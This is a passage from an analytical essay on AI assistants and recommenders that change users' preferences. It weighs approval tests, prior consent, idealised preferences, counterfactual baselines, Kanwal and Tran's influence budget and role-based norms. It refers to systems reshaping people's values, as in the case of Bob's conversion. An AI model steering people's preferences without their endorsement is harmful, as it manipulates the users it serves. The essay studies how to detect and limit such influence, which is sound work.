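Most people would approve of the influence described in the conspiracy study, which is roughly the reverse of what happens to Bob. We seem to object only to some kinds of influence, and a test that identifies the objectionable kinds would help.

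One test is whether the person approves afterwards of what the system did. Pettigrew discusses this test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forbidding anything. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had pointed out that the test often seems to give the wrong answer when a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, because she may approve of the nudge only as a result of that change. The same problem arises with Bob the believer, who approves of everything the system did.

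Asking people beforehand whether they want their preferences to change avoids this problem. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, his tastes will move towards hers. Giang wants this change, so an assistant that helped him see more of Gail would be serving him. Bob would refuse in advance, and so would the child-free woman who does not want her outlook to change.

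This seems a better test, and the assistant could apply it by asking Maya which new tastes she would be glad to acquire. The test still has gaps. Diana would now refuse the nudge that she will later be glad of, and people cannot consent to changes they do not foresee. A person's wishes about her own preferences can also change along with those preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such wishes, because its reward functions evaluate events and actions but not the change from one reward function to another.

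### What an informed person would want

A popular answer is that a system should serve what someone would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for humanity as a whole in 2004, and philosophers had earlier imagined an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system should serve the later preferences when they changed because the person learned something. If Maya would always have enjoyed climbing, she knows more in autumn than she did in spring, and the assistant should serve her autumn preferences. The same goes for someone who corrects a false belief or thinks a decision through.

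But this answer does not help when a taste itself changes. If practice gave Maya a new liking, her old dislike was not a mistake. The child-free woman already has all the information and would still change. Preferences can also adapt to addiction or oppression, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that we cannot call the resulting preferences better informed. The answer is also hard to apply because nobody is ever in the ideal state. A system has to guess what someone in that state would say, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method of learning rewards could recover it.

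### How the person would have changed anyway

Another approach is to measure the system's influence against what would have happened without it. The assistant should support Maya's climbing if she would have taken it up anyway, but should not push her into it otherwise.

Such a baseline is easiest to define for a system that people can do without. Kanwal and Tran cite a study that made this comparison by randomly assigning people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US elections. Those who did so followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But nobody can observe the life that an individual such as Maya would have led without her assistant. A recommender also has to show something, so its designers must decide whether "inaction" means showing the newest items, the most popular ones or a random selection.

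Even an accurate baseline may not deserve any special authority. Without help, some people drift into addiction, and an assistant that respected this drift would not be helping them. People also use tutors and therapists partly because they want to change in ways they could not manage alone. Derek would keep his ambition to be a poet without the system, so a system that served his natural preferences would still push him into a life he will hate.

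### Limits on how much a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran regard some influence as unavoidable and propose to limit it. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, using some measure of distance *d*, and cap the total over time:

$$\sum_{t} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

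A separate limit applies at each step, so that preferences cannot change sharply all at once. For a teaching program, the baseline could be the effect of a human tutor rather than inaction.

This allows Maya's assistant to offer her a few evenings at the wall without letting it change her preferences drastically. But a lasting change keeps adding to the total. Suppose climbing lessons move her preferences by 0.2 from where they would have been, and they then stay there. The sum still grows by 0.2 every month, so a budget of 2 runs out after ten months. The assistant would then have to undo a change that she may be happy with. A designer can avoid this by raising *B* for longer periods, or by counting only new movement, which would be closer to what we care about. The formula also compares only averages, so the measured change might be zero if the assistant were equally likely to push Maya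 to either of two opposite extremes.

Kanwal and Tran add four other constraints. The system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values, and it should not worsen factual errors that shape what she wants. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. Finally, she should endorse the outcome when she looks back on it. Bob's conversion would satisfy this last constraint, so the limits on influence and on false beliefs have to exclude cases like his.

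They offer this as a sketch and have not tested it in a working system. They leave open the distance measure, the size of the budget and the baseline, and say each reflects a normative choice. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences are already changing in a harmful direction. Limits on influence are still useful when designers cannot agree which changes are good, because they restrict the damage from a wrong judgment.

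### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant, which helps someone across her whole life, should follow standards for what a good assistant does rather than treat preferences as its final target. The people affected should negotiate those standards, which would differ between systems as they do between teachers and doctors. Preferences can still guide a system with a narrow task, such as buying groceries, where people know how they weigh price against quality.

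Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which earlier and later preferences conflict. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant has to maximise her preferences, it must first decide whether the earlier or later ones count. But people in helping roles regularly deal with such conflicts without a theory of the self. A good helper might remind Alice of what she said, ask whether her reasons have changed, and then order the meal, since it is her body and one fast-food meal does little harm. The same helper might be much firmer if she had asked for help in giving up alcohol. Carroll and colleagues also find it somewhat reassuring that people generally manage to help one another acceptably.

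One objection is that norms can be wrong and can also change. A society might agree on standards that keep some people subordinate or that suit the companies selling the assistants. Negotiation also takes part of the decision away from the person whose life it affects. And a standard such as "respect the user's considered wishes" does not settle the difficult question of when Alice's second instruction counts as considered. Someone still has to decide whether she can cancel the first one immediately, after a day's delay, or only by a procedure she agreed to in advance. That is a smaller question than which Alice is the real one, and people can revise the answer once they see how it works.
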